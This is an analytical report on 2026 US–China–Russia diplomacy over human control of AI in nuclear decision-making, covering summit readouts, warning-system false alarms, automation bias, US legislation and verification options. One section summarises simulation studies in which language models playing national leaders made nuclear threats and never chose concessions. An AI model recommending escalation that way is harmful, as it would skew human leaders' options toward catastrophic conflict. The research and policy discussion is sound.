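Putin spoke about AI again on 26 November, at a Moscow conference hosted by the bank Sber. He said that more autonomous systems and AI agents could make the technology an even more powerful tool in human hands, for creating things and for doing harm, "including in the military sphere" (RIA Novosti, *ИИ может стать еще более мощным оружием в руках человека, заявил Путин*, 2026). The Russian business agency Prime reported him saying that leaders had discussed broad international cooperation on AI in Shenzhen (*Путин рассказал, что на саммите АТЭС обсуждалось сотрудничество в области ИИ*, 2026), but he was referring to the whole APEC summit of 21 economies. Neither agency's report connects AI with nuclear command or with the promised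 dialogue. As of 5 December, none of the three governments had said publicly when the dialogue would begin or whether it would cover AI.

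## What Trump and Xi agreed on AI in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time. They set up a dialogue between their governments and agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. According to Bessent, they also agreed in Shenzhen that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. Russia took no part, and none of the known outcomes repeats the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons.

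### The Lima statement after Biden

Trump's administration kept the principle of human control of nuclear use that it inherited from Biden, but it let the dialogue on AI lapse, which had met once under Biden.

*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a newspaper report from the week of the Beijing summit, quotes someone who had urged Trump's incoming team to "really pick up that dialogue". This person recalled that the team's view was "far more laissez-faire" and that it did not seem very interested. Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, finds it remarkable in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without official talks on AI. Xiao counts from the Geneva meeting of May 2024, so Biden was still president for the first eight months of the gap.

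Trump's officials twice restated the broad American policy on human control of nuclear weapons use, at the UN and for the NPT review conference. Those statements are about American weapons, whereas in Lima in 2024 China had also affirmed the principle. The Trump administration is not known to have asked China to reaffirm it. Nor is it known to have endorsed or rejected the Lima sentence itself, though an official could have done either in a remark that drew no attention.

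The United States voted against a 2025 UN resolution whose preamble took note of the 2024 Biden–Xi statement made in Lima. The vote is poor evidence that the US government disowned the statement, because Washington's stated objection was to something else. It seems fairest to say that the Trump administration ignored the statement. Trump had little reason to advertise one of Biden's achievements, and the statement was easy to ignore because it had set up no meetings or procedures that he would have had to end. Without these, outsiders cannot tell whether a government has forgotten the statement or is keeping to it.

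### Beijing, May 2026

Mythos, a commercial AI model that the American company Anthropic unveiled in the spring, brought the two governments back to the subject. It alarmed both Washington and Beijing, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*. Before Trump's visit, officials quietly explored reviving talks on an emergency channel. A senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted a line of communication for AI like those in many other areas.

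Bessent discussed the same model on CNBC that month. He expected similar jumps in ability from Google and OpenAI, and said the Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks to make sure they patched their vulnerabilities, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He also doubted that the talks would happen if China were ahead in the technology. He said the United States would put its own best practices and values into the guardrails "and then roll those out to the world". This approach was poorly suited to preparing a common position with China, which has resisted American rules for AI for years.

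In the Lima statement, Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, which concerns how a state handles its own arsenal. In May, officials were worried instead about what anyone with access to a powerful model like Mythos could do to banks and other networks. The two problems would overlap if someone used such a model to break into a nuclear warning system, but neither government is known to have made that connection in public.

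The summit produced little on AI or nuclear weapons. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May is mostly about trade, and its nuclear claims concern other countries. The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed that Iran cannot have a nuclear weapon and had confirmed a shared goal of denuclearizing North Korea. The Arms Control Association pointed out that Chinese statements affirmed neither claim.

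Two days later, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the presidents had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed on a dialogue between the two governments. His remarks, reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), are about developing and governing AI for the good of humanity and do not mention weapons. Chatham House had hoped that the presidents would tell each other which AI-related risks of nuclear escalation worried them, but no such exchange has become public.

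### Washington, September 2026

The dialogue took four months to start. Over the summer, Reuters' sources expected a first round in September, before Xi's state visit, with Bessent leading the American side. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge thought a first meeting was unlikely to solve any major problem and that the two sides would try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier AI model (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). The teams met shortly before the visit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that they held "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" as part of consultations on economic and trade issues.

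Which officials attend affects what such talks can cover. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists who takes part as the first thing to settle. It describes the 2024 meeting in Geneva as focused on military uses of AI but "a mismatch", because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the meeting as feeling like one for "setting up the table". The 2026 talks may have been better matched, but they were further from nuclear weapons, since a treasury secretary can discuss bank security with some authority but has none over warning satellites or launch procedures.

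Trump posted on the morning of 24 September that "Super Intelligence (SI) will be a big topic of discussion" at the summit, but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026). At the meeting, Xi called for safeguards to keep AI "under human control", as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports.

Xi's phrase resembles the Lima statement, but it refers to human control of AI, whereas the Lima statement referred to human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A state could keep all its AI under firm control and still break the Lima commitment by handing the launch decision to an automatic device that uses no AI. A company could also lose control of an AI model that has nothing to do with weapons, which would not affect the Lima commitment. The similar wording is therefore not enough to show that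 Xi renewed the Lima statement.

Both governments published their results within a day of each other. The American column below is based on The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), which describes the White House fact sheet in detail. The Chinese column is based on Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| Subject | White House fact sheet | Chinese list of outcomes |
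|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Nuclear weapons | Iran can never have one | Iran should honour its commitment not to develop them |
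| Crisis communication between the militaries | Not in The Korea Times' account | A memorandum "as soon as possible" |

The Chinese list mentions nuclear weapons only in connection with Iran, and the American fact sheet seems to do the same. The White House added that the leaders had discussed North Korea, but did not say what they had concluded. Neither the dialogue nor the channel has a stated link to nuclear command.

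The two texts are otherwise close enough to suggest that officials had agreed on most of the wording, except for the name of the technology. The White House announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to call it "super intelligence", because Trump thinks that "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The Chinese list calls it AI throughout.

The headline of *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the new channel to a nuclear hotline. The comparison is the outlet's own, and it overstates what exists, since neither government has defined an incident or named the officials who would answer. The idea is still sound. If an AI agent belonging to an American company broke into a Chinese network on its own, Washington could use the channel to explain that it had not ordered an attack. This message would matter most if the network served China's nuclear forces.

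The September summit went further on crisis communication than Lima, which had produced no crisis hotline, but the two governments only undertook to establish an incident channel. A working channel would require officials to send messages, and each government would notice if the other stayed silent.

Xinhua also reports that the Chinese and American militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention. The item does not mention AI, but a reliable line between the two militaries would probably do more to prevent a nuclear war from starting by mistake than an exchange of views on the benefits of super intelligence.

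Trump also urged Xi in September to produce more refined petroleum. Two months later, more fuel was one of the four points in the Shenzhen declaration that Putin joined. AI was not one of the four points, although it had its own paragraph in both September documents.

### The November round

The September documents included a promise of another exchange by or in November, which The Korea Times took to mean the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen. Bessent more or less confirmed this reading on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a syndicated news report, quotes from his prepared remarks, in which he said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He described the dialogue as a guard against shared risks and a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our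 two systems". It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session that month.

Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices on evaluating and testing advanced models before their release, and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". The second topic is the closest that the known plans for the dialogue come to human control, but it again concerns the technology in general, and nothing in the quoted remarks suggests that Bessent had weapons in mind. An exchange of practices could be more useful than another affirmation, because it would require each side to describe what it does. If the subject were nuclear warning, American officers might explain how they stop colleagues from trusting a machine's label too readily.

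He also warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

### What Bessent described

Trump gave the first account of the AI discussion in an interview with NBC on 19 November. He and Xi had talked about super intelligence and thought there should be at least "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They had not gone into what "minimum" meant. The same day, Trump said he opposed strong regulation of the technology and would not allow it.

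Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese readout of the two-way meeting, appeared that evening and has one sentence on AI. According to that sentence, Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". It does not mention military AI or nuclear weapons, and it reports Xi's view rather than an agreement between the two presidents. Elsewhere, the readout does describe an agreement, on a plan to map out how the two countries will build their "constructive" relationship.

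Bessent went much further on CNBC the next day, after returning from China. He called the understanding on military AI one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. AsiaOne quotes him describing it in three ways that differ in meaning.

| Wording | What it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Lima: "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Nuclear use | Human control |
| Bessent: "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Every military decision by AI | Human involvement |
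| Bessent: SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" | Major actions | Some limit on autonomy |
| Bessent: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | The start of a major operation | Human involvement |

A general could approve a week-long air campaign and then leave an AI system to pick the targets and timing of each strike. This is acceptable under Bessent's last version, because a human was involved when the operation began. It is acceptable under his first version only if someone also takes part in choosing the targets. Under the middle version, it depends on whether a single strike counts as a "major" action, a term he did not define.

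All three versions are wider than the Lima sentence in that they cover more than nuclear weapons. An agreement on non-nuclear operations would be the hardest to get and would matter most, because both countries have reasons to want drones and targeting software that act faster than people can. The word "major" lets each government decide which of its operations are exempt, which may be why the presidents could agree on it, if they did.

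Bessent's account covers nuclear strikes without mentioning them, because any nuclear strike is a major military action. On a generous reading, his first version even requires more than the Lima sentence. If a model's judgement that a hot spot is a missile counts as a military decision, then a person must also be involved at the warning stage, which Lima did not require.

"Involved" is weaker than "control". An officer who forwards a model's recommendation is involved in what follows but does not control it. The same is true of an officer who could have stopped an automatic process but did not react in time. Bessent's first two versions also apply only to AI, while the Lima sentence is not limited to AI. A government that followed only his account could therefore give up some of what Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024.

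### One official's word

The larger weakness is the source, Bessent's interview. The Lima statement had two matching readouts, but the Trump–Xi understanding has no known written text. No Chinese official is known to have confirmed or denied Bessent's version, and the Chinese readout contains nothing as specific. Eight days after the interview, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

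Bessent may have been referring to a written document when he defended the understanding against the charge that competition would undermine it, because he spoke of what applies "when it says that both sides agree". But people talk loosely on television, and "it" may refer to nothing in particular. If a text existed, the White House would have had strong reason to publish it, as it quickly did with its fact sheet in September.

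Bessent was in a good position to know what the presidents had discussed, because he had led the American side of the dialogue and travelled to China for the summit. His account is also compatible with the Chinese one, since an AI system that launched a major operation alone would not be under human control. But he runs the Treasury, not the Pentagon, and he was promoting the trip. Trump's own version from the day before was much vaguer. Bessent may have taken a general remark by Xi about human control and given it a military meaning that Trump's side found useful.

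China's silence does not show whether it accepted the American claim. American accounts of these meetings have reported agreements before that Chinese accounts left out. In May, Washington reported agreement on Iran's nuclear weapons and Beijing did not. By September, China's own list of outcomes included the point about Iran, in softer words, but not the goal of denuclearizing North Korea. An American claim that China has not confirmed may therefore be premature, or China may never have accepted it, and two weeks is too short to tell which is true here.

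Trump and Xi probably talked about keeping humans in charge of AI, and may well have discussed military uses. It is much less certain that Xi accepted a limit on "major military actions". China would be harder to hold to this understanding than to the Lima statement.

Bessent attributed the understanding to Trump and Xi alone, so even on the most favourable reading of his interview, it places no obligation on Russia. Putin's remark that AI also came up in the three-way meeting does not change that.

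### Before the G20

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. It would be their fourth meeting of the year, and trade already takes priority. They still have to complete the tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and decide what to do about a tariff truce that expires in January. Bessent said he was approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view".

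Military AI is not known to be on the Miami agenda, but the presidents would not need much time for it. Officials could turn one of Bessent's three sentences into joint wording, or copy the Lima sentence, which China has already accepted in both languages. Either would fit naturally in the relationship plan that the two sides promised in Shenzhen. If they don't agree on joint wording, a line in the Chinese readout confirming the limit on AI in "major" operations would support Bessent's account better than a second interview would.

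## What a pledge of human control rules out, and how it could be checked

If Putin, Trump and Xi adopted the Lima sentence word for word, very little would change in Russia's command posts, because Russian doctrine already reserves the decision to the president and the sentence does not cover warning systems. It might constrain Perimeter, the system built to retaliate after the death of the country's leaders, but only if Russia had removed the duty officers or planned to. The pledge would mainly affect later choices. Having such a system gives Russia more reason than most countries to consider automating the final launch decision, and it would have told two other nuclear powers, in a shared text, that a person would still decide.

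The value of that promise depends on how a nuclear decision is likely to go wrong. The Lima sentence rules out a machine launching by itself, but not a person giving the order because a machine had misinformed them.

### Eight minutes

Land-based missiles take about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. The breakdown below shows how much of that time a president would have to decide. The real figures are secret and would vary with the attack, so these round numbers are only illustrative.

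| Step | Minutes used | Minutes left |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the heat of the rockets | 2 | 28 |
| The missiles rise far enough for radars to see them | 7 | 21 |
| Officers compare the two sources and assess the attack | 3 | 18 |
| Officers reach the president and advisers and brief them | 3 | 15 |
| Time set aside to send the order and launch before impact | 7 | 8 |

That leaves eight minutes. A missile from a submarine near the coast might arrive in 12 minutes, but the same steps take 22, so a president who wanted to launch before impact would have to skip some of them.

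AI could save less time than its supporters might hope, because no software can make a missile rise above a radar's horizon sooner. If AI cut the assessment from three minutes to one, the president would have ten minutes instead of eight. The two extra minutes would help, but officials could easily use them up by asking for another option.

The deadline also exists only if a president wants to fire before the enemy's missiles land. American and Russian submarines at sea would probably survive a first strike, so either president could wait for proof of an attack. Promising never to launch on warning alone would therefore give them much more time than any promise about AI, but neither country has offered to do so.

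During those eight minutes, the president sees conclusions drawn from the signals, not the signals themselves. The president's choice satisfies the Lima sentence even if AI models have identified the heat as missiles and ranked the responses. But if the model had classified the heat as sunlight, nobody would have woken the president to make a choice.

### How often an alarm would be real

Even a very accurate warning system gives mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one alert in 10,000 comes from a real attack. An automated system examines every alert, recognises 99% of real attacks, and wrongly sounds the alarm for 0.1% of the other alerts.

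In a million alerts there would be 100 real attacks, and the system would catch 99 of them. The other 999,900 alerts would be reflections, space launches and faults, and the system would sound the alarm for about 1,000 of those. The chance that any given alarm is real is therefore

99 ÷ (99 + 1,000) ≈ 9%.

The alarm is still informative, because it raises the probability of an attack from 0.01% to 9%. But ten out of eleven alarms are false, and someone who knows only that the system catches 99% of attacks could easily assume that most alarms are real.

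The same arithmetic shows which improvements would help.

| Change to the example | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| The system recognises 99.9% of attacks, not 99% | 9% |
| It gives a tenth as many false alarms | 50% |
| A second system, equally good and fully independent, agrees | 99% |
| A second system agrees, but repeats one in ten of the first one's false alarms | 50% |
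| A second system agrees, but repeats all of the first one's errors | 9% |

The last three rows quantify the danger of letting one AI model interpret both the satellite and the radar data. If the shared model causes both to be wrong at once, even occasionally, most of the benefit of a second source disappears.

The assumed rate of one in 10,000 is probably too high for peacetime, since no nuclear attack has happened since warning systems were built, but it could be too low in a severe crisis. Someone has to estimate this starting figure by judging what the other side is likely to do, because the sensors cannot supply it.

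Past false alarms ended when officers went back to the original data. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence command showed a large Soviet attack because someone had fed a training scenario into the live system. Officers checked with the satellite and radar crews, who had seen nothing. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced false missile warnings at the same headquarters, and a similar check exposed the error. These checks worked because the sensor crews' information did not come from the computers that showed the attacks.

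### What Petrov doubted

Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. A new satellite system reported, with its highest reliability rating, that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations between the two countries were very poor. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people.

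Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five, and that he did not fully trust the system because it was so new. Ground radars detected nothing in the following minutes. Investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

Petrov supplied a starting estimate of how likely an attack was, which the sensors could not provide. The satellites measured only infrared light, and that measurement could not show that starting a nuclear war with five missiles would be absurd. Petrov knew this and was willing to act on it, though he said afterwards that he had been only about half sure.

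Petrov's doubt should not be turned into a general rule. Most of the story comes from his own account, given years later. He had no authority to launch anything, and officers above him might also have dismissed the warning. If the attack had been real, the same doubt would have delayed the Soviet leadership by minutes it could not spare. A modern model given the position of the sun might even have rejected the signal before he saw it. But such a model would have had to be trained on simulated nuclear attacks, since there are no real examples, so it would have reflected the assumptions of whoever wrote the simulations.

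Petrov worked in warning and assessment. A government could replace an officer in that role with software and still keep human control "over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as Biden and Xi put it.

### People and automated advice

Experiments on automation bias suggest that many people in Petrov's position would have passed the warning on. In the best-known one, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999, 80 students performed a simulated flight task using gauges that were always right. Some also had an automated aid that they knew was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to report a problem, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

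These were students with nothing at stake, but Mosier and colleagues found the same tendency in professional airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots shut down a healthy engine after an automated message falsely reported a fire, although other instruments showed no sign of one.

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) is closer to the military problem. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and let them change their answers after advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, people who knew a little trusted it too much, and people with more experience used it more sensibly. This supports training, but suggests that a short course might be worse than none. However, the participants were members of the public looking at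 pictures, not officers with only minutes to decide, and no ethical experiment could reproduce what a president would feel.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because an officer who has seen ten false alarms for every real one will learn to dismiss them all. Having a human in the chain therefore creates a chance to correct errors, but does not guarantee caution or accuracy. That chance is greater if the officer has other data, time to look at it and permission to disagree.

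### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) examines what AI itself would recommend. Three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played opposing leaders in 21 simulated crises, some with a deadline. Each turn, a model chose an action from a numbered ladder, on which tactical nuclear use began at 450 and 1,000 meant full strategic nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation could randomly replace the chosen action with a higher one.

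All the models made nuclear threats, but they used tactical nuclear weapons less often and rarely reached strategic war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice without choosing it, because the random element escalated its choice, once from a final nuclear warning (950) and once from an expanded nuclear campaign (725). Any leader, human or AI, who chooses 725 and expects the war to stay at that level can make the same mistake.

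The models in *AI Arms and Influence* never chose even a symbolic concession when they were losing, which is the paper's most relevant finding for decision support. They sometimes became less aggressive, but they did not accommodate the other side. The paper tentatively suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that the models may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. If a model with this tendency drew up a president's list of responses, it might leave out waiting or offering the enemy a way out, and the president might not notice the omission.

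These results come from a small number of games in which the models played the leader, a role that no nuclear power is known to have proposed for them. Their makers have since released newer models. The ladder and the instructions also affect the result, since a game about nuclear escalation encourages players to escalate. Comparing the models with human players helps with that last problem. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play a fictional US–China crisis in teams and then had older language models simulate such teams. The experts and the models broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and small changes to the scenario affected them significantly. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing beyond escalation to proliferation and arms control.

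These experiments show that a model's recommendations can lean in one direction without any sign of malfunction, so a test for technical faults alone would miss the lean. They don't show how a military system would behave, because a classified model built to label infrared signals has little in common with a chatbot that plays a head of state.

### American law and other stronger wordings

Within weeks of the Lima meeting, Congress went slightly further than Biden and Xi's statement there. The text of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2025 came out in early December 2024, and Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked the bill's clause on nuclear weapons to the two leaders' position. Biden signed the bill later that month.

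Section 1638 of the *FY2025 National Defense Authorization Act* makes it US policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Congress gives three examples: the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

Congress's wording covers the transmission and execution of an order, which the Lima sentence leaves out. The word "positive" also implies that somebody has to do something, such as turn a key, so a process that goes ahead unless an officer stops it would not qualify. But Congress wrote "should" rather than "shall", defined none of the terms, and required no report on whether the Pentagon follows the policy.

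The section does not prevent the use of AI in early warning. In it, Congress describes AI as an opportunity to strengthen early-warning networks and make planning more efficient, but urges particular care. Encode, a campaign group that helped to develop the provision, also describes the policy in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as allowing AI in early warning and strategic communications while leaving the final authorisation to humans.

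Congress does not appear to have amended section 1638 since. Trump signed the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 on 18 December 2025. Two summaries of its nuclear provisions, the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* and Liang's (2026) *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight*, mention no change to the section, and LawAI, a legal research institute, does not list nuclear command among the act's notable AI provisions. The closest measure is a Pentagon steering committee on military AI in general, which must assess, among other things, whether humans can override AI (DefenseScoop, 2025).

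A firmer rule has been before the Senate since June 2026. The Armed Services Committee's draft act for fiscal 2027 would ban using AI or autonomy for the "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties sought such a ban in 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill eight days before the committee finished its work.

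The full text, section 1647 of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), is better than the Lima sentence in two respects. It uses "may not", and it defines autonomy broadly enough to include simple automatic devices. But a lawyer looking for exceptions would find several:

- The ban applies "except as may be provided in another statute".
- It restricts the secretary of defence and does not mention the president.
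- The section as a whole applies only to lethal autonomous weapons and to AI used in lethal targeting. Early warning probably falls outside it, and it is arguable whether every nuclear command system falls inside.
- Nothing in the section is to prevent the rapid deployment of AI-based capabilities "in a national security crisis", which is when anyone would be considering a nuclear launch.
- The committee describes the section as temporary, until the technology matures enough to need less direct oversight.

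The crisis exception probably does not cancel the ban, because the same sentence protects only the "lawful use" of military capabilities, though it is odd that the text leaves this unclear.

The bill is not known to have become law. A vote to open debate on it failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, short of the 60 votes required (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its own version of the defence act, but the Senate had only its committee's text (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). On 22 October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include limits on military AI (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

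Applied to the warning example, the wordings compare as follows.

| Wording | Warning and assessment | Options | Decision | Sending the order | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima statement, 2024 | No | No | Yes | No | Political |
| US, British and French formula, 2022 | If "critical" | If "critical" | Yes | If "critical" | Political |
| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | Probably | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Recommendation |
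| Section 1638, 2024 | Only a general safeguard | No | Assumes the president decides | Yes | US policy in statute |
| Senate Bill 4784, 2026 | Probably not | No | Yes | No | Would bind the Pentagon |

None of them would clearly have protected the check that ended the 1979 alarm. A wording that did would have to be much more concrete. The three governments could promise, for instance, that no leader will receive a warning of attack until an officer has examined data from two kinds of sensor, that no single AI model will interpret both, and that every list of options will include waiting. Such a text would govern parts of daily operations, so it would be far harder to negotiate than the Lima sentence, and each government would want to know whether the others were obeying it.

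### Why nobody can simply inspect the software

Arms control inspectors have mostly checked physical objects. Under New START, American and Russian teams could each make up to 18 inspection visits a year, and on some visits they counted the warheads on a missile they had chosen. Software is easier to hide and move than a missile silo. A technician could install one version for the inspectors and another after they left, and satellite images would not show the change.

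A government would also be reckless to show inspectors the code. Anyone who knows exactly how a warning system separates missiles from noise knows how to hide a missile or fake an attack. The government would have to trust the inspecting country with information that could disable its deterrent, just to reassure that country about a launch decision the government never intended to automate.

Even full access would leave much uncertain. A neural network, the kind of software behind most current AI, consists of millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, and engineers cannot read them as a list of rules. They can test the system on examples, but they cannot test it in the case that matters, a real nuclear attack.

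The hardest part of checking such a pledge is that human control lies mostly outside the software. The same program might advise an attentive officer in one command post and, in another, a tired one who has approved its last 500 labels without looking. Changing a single line could switch a system from "wait for approval" to "proceed unless stopped". An inspector can confirm that a chair and a key exist, but not that the person in the chair feels free to refuse, or that no other route bypasses them.

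Cryptography could solve a small part of the verification problem. A government could publish a digital fingerprint of its software, which reveals nothing about the contents, and later prove that a given copy matches it. A match would show that the copy was unchanged, but not what the software does or whether that copy is the one connected to the missiles.

### What could take the place of inspection

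**Published doctrine** is the easiest substitute, and the General Assembly asked for it in 2025. A useful document would say at which stages a government uses AI and what an officer must do before passing on a warning. The United States publishes the most, partly because Congress debates in public, and Russian and Chinese readers can find any loophole in Senate Bill 4784 as easily as Americans can. A government could publish a false doctrine, but it would have to deceive its own officers or let many of them know the doctrine was false, which makes the lie riskier to maintain than a vague sentence in a readout. Russia has described its practice in one passage and warned against "ill-considered" transparency, so it would probably agree to publish general principles and little more.

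**Exchanges between experts** can cover details that no government would publish. A good precedent dates from the end of 1999, when people feared that computers would misread the year 2000. Russian officers joined Americans at an air base in Colorado to watch missile-warning data, so that neither side would mistake a computer fault for an attack. The arrangement lasted only a few weeks. In June 2000 Putin and Bill Clinton agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow, but it never opened. The idea is therefore workable, but fragile unless both sides fear the same fault at the same time. Experts could start with a subject that reveals little, such as how each country trains officers to question an automated label.

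**Incident notification** has the best legal foundation. In a 1971 agreement of unlimited duration, Washington and Moscow promised to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, and this could create a risk of nuclear war. A false missile report from an AI system would fit that description quite well. China is not a party to the agreement, but the AI incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September could carry such messages between Washington and Beijing. Neither government has linked the channel to nuclear command.

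Notifying the other side of a fault gives it evidence it can use. If the recipient has noticed the same strange activity, both countries learn that the channel works. But governments will not report every fault, because a report also reveals to an adversary when the warning system was unreliable. To report faults, they would first need reliable internal records. The repository of AI incidents in Senate Bill 4784, which the committee wants the Pentagon to model on aviation safety reporting, could provide some for the United States, but they would stay inside the American government.

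Russia says it wants agreed definitions before anything else. If "human control" were defined to mean that a person has seen the original data and can stop the process, the three governments could no longer use the phrase for three different practices. But waiting for definitions could delay any pledge indefinitely, and it would be quicker to agree on specific cases instead. Officials could take the 1983 alarm, change one detail at a time, and ask whether each version would count as human control. Any disagreements would show where the governments understand the term differently.

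Incident notification looks the most promising of the four because of the evidence it produces, and expert exchanges would make it work better. Publishing doctrine is worth asking for regardless, but agreeing on definitions should not be a condition for the other three.

### Is an unverifiable pledge worth having?

The best historical argument in its favour is from 1991. That September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service abroad and at sea, and Gorbachev made a similar pledge within about a week. Both countries removed thousands of weapons from deployment without a treaty or inspectors. Each leader already wanted to withdraw the weapons, and the announcements let them act together.

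A pledge of human control could work in a similar way inside a government. An officer or engineer who objects to automating part of the launch process can point to the president's own words. Supporters of the automation would have to hide it from allies and legislators as well as from the enemy. A shared pledge also weakens what is probably their strongest argument, that the other side is doing it. Russia's signature would matter most here, because American planners worry about Russian forces at least as much as Chinese ones.

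One argument against a pledge of human control is that leaders may come to overestimate how much it reduces the danger. In January 1994, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming their strategic missiles at each other's countries. Neither side could verify that the other had complied, and crews could restore the old targets within minutes. Clinton still repeatedly told audiences that no Russian missiles were pointed at American children. This was true in a sense, but it made the danger sound much smaller than it was.

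The Soviet Union's record on biological weapons is worse. It joined the 1972 convention that banned them, which had no inspection system, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Its pledge also gave other governments a reason to stop looking for such a programme.

A leader would be less tempted to build a secret automatic launcher than a secret weapon, because doing so would mean giving up power to the launcher. Outright violation of the Lima sentence is therefore fairly unlikely, with or without inspectors. The more likely harm is false reassurance, as in 1994. After presidents announce that humans control nuclear weapons, the public may conclude that the problem of AI is solved, while countries keep adding software to the warning and planning stages, where no one has promised anything.

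On balance the pledge is still worth having, since states give up almost nothing by making it and it rules out one very bad option. The false reassurance comes mostly from how leaders describe it. A president could accurately say that the states have agreed that a machine will not give the order, but have not agreed on what information machines may provide to the person who does, which is the subject of the next negotiation.
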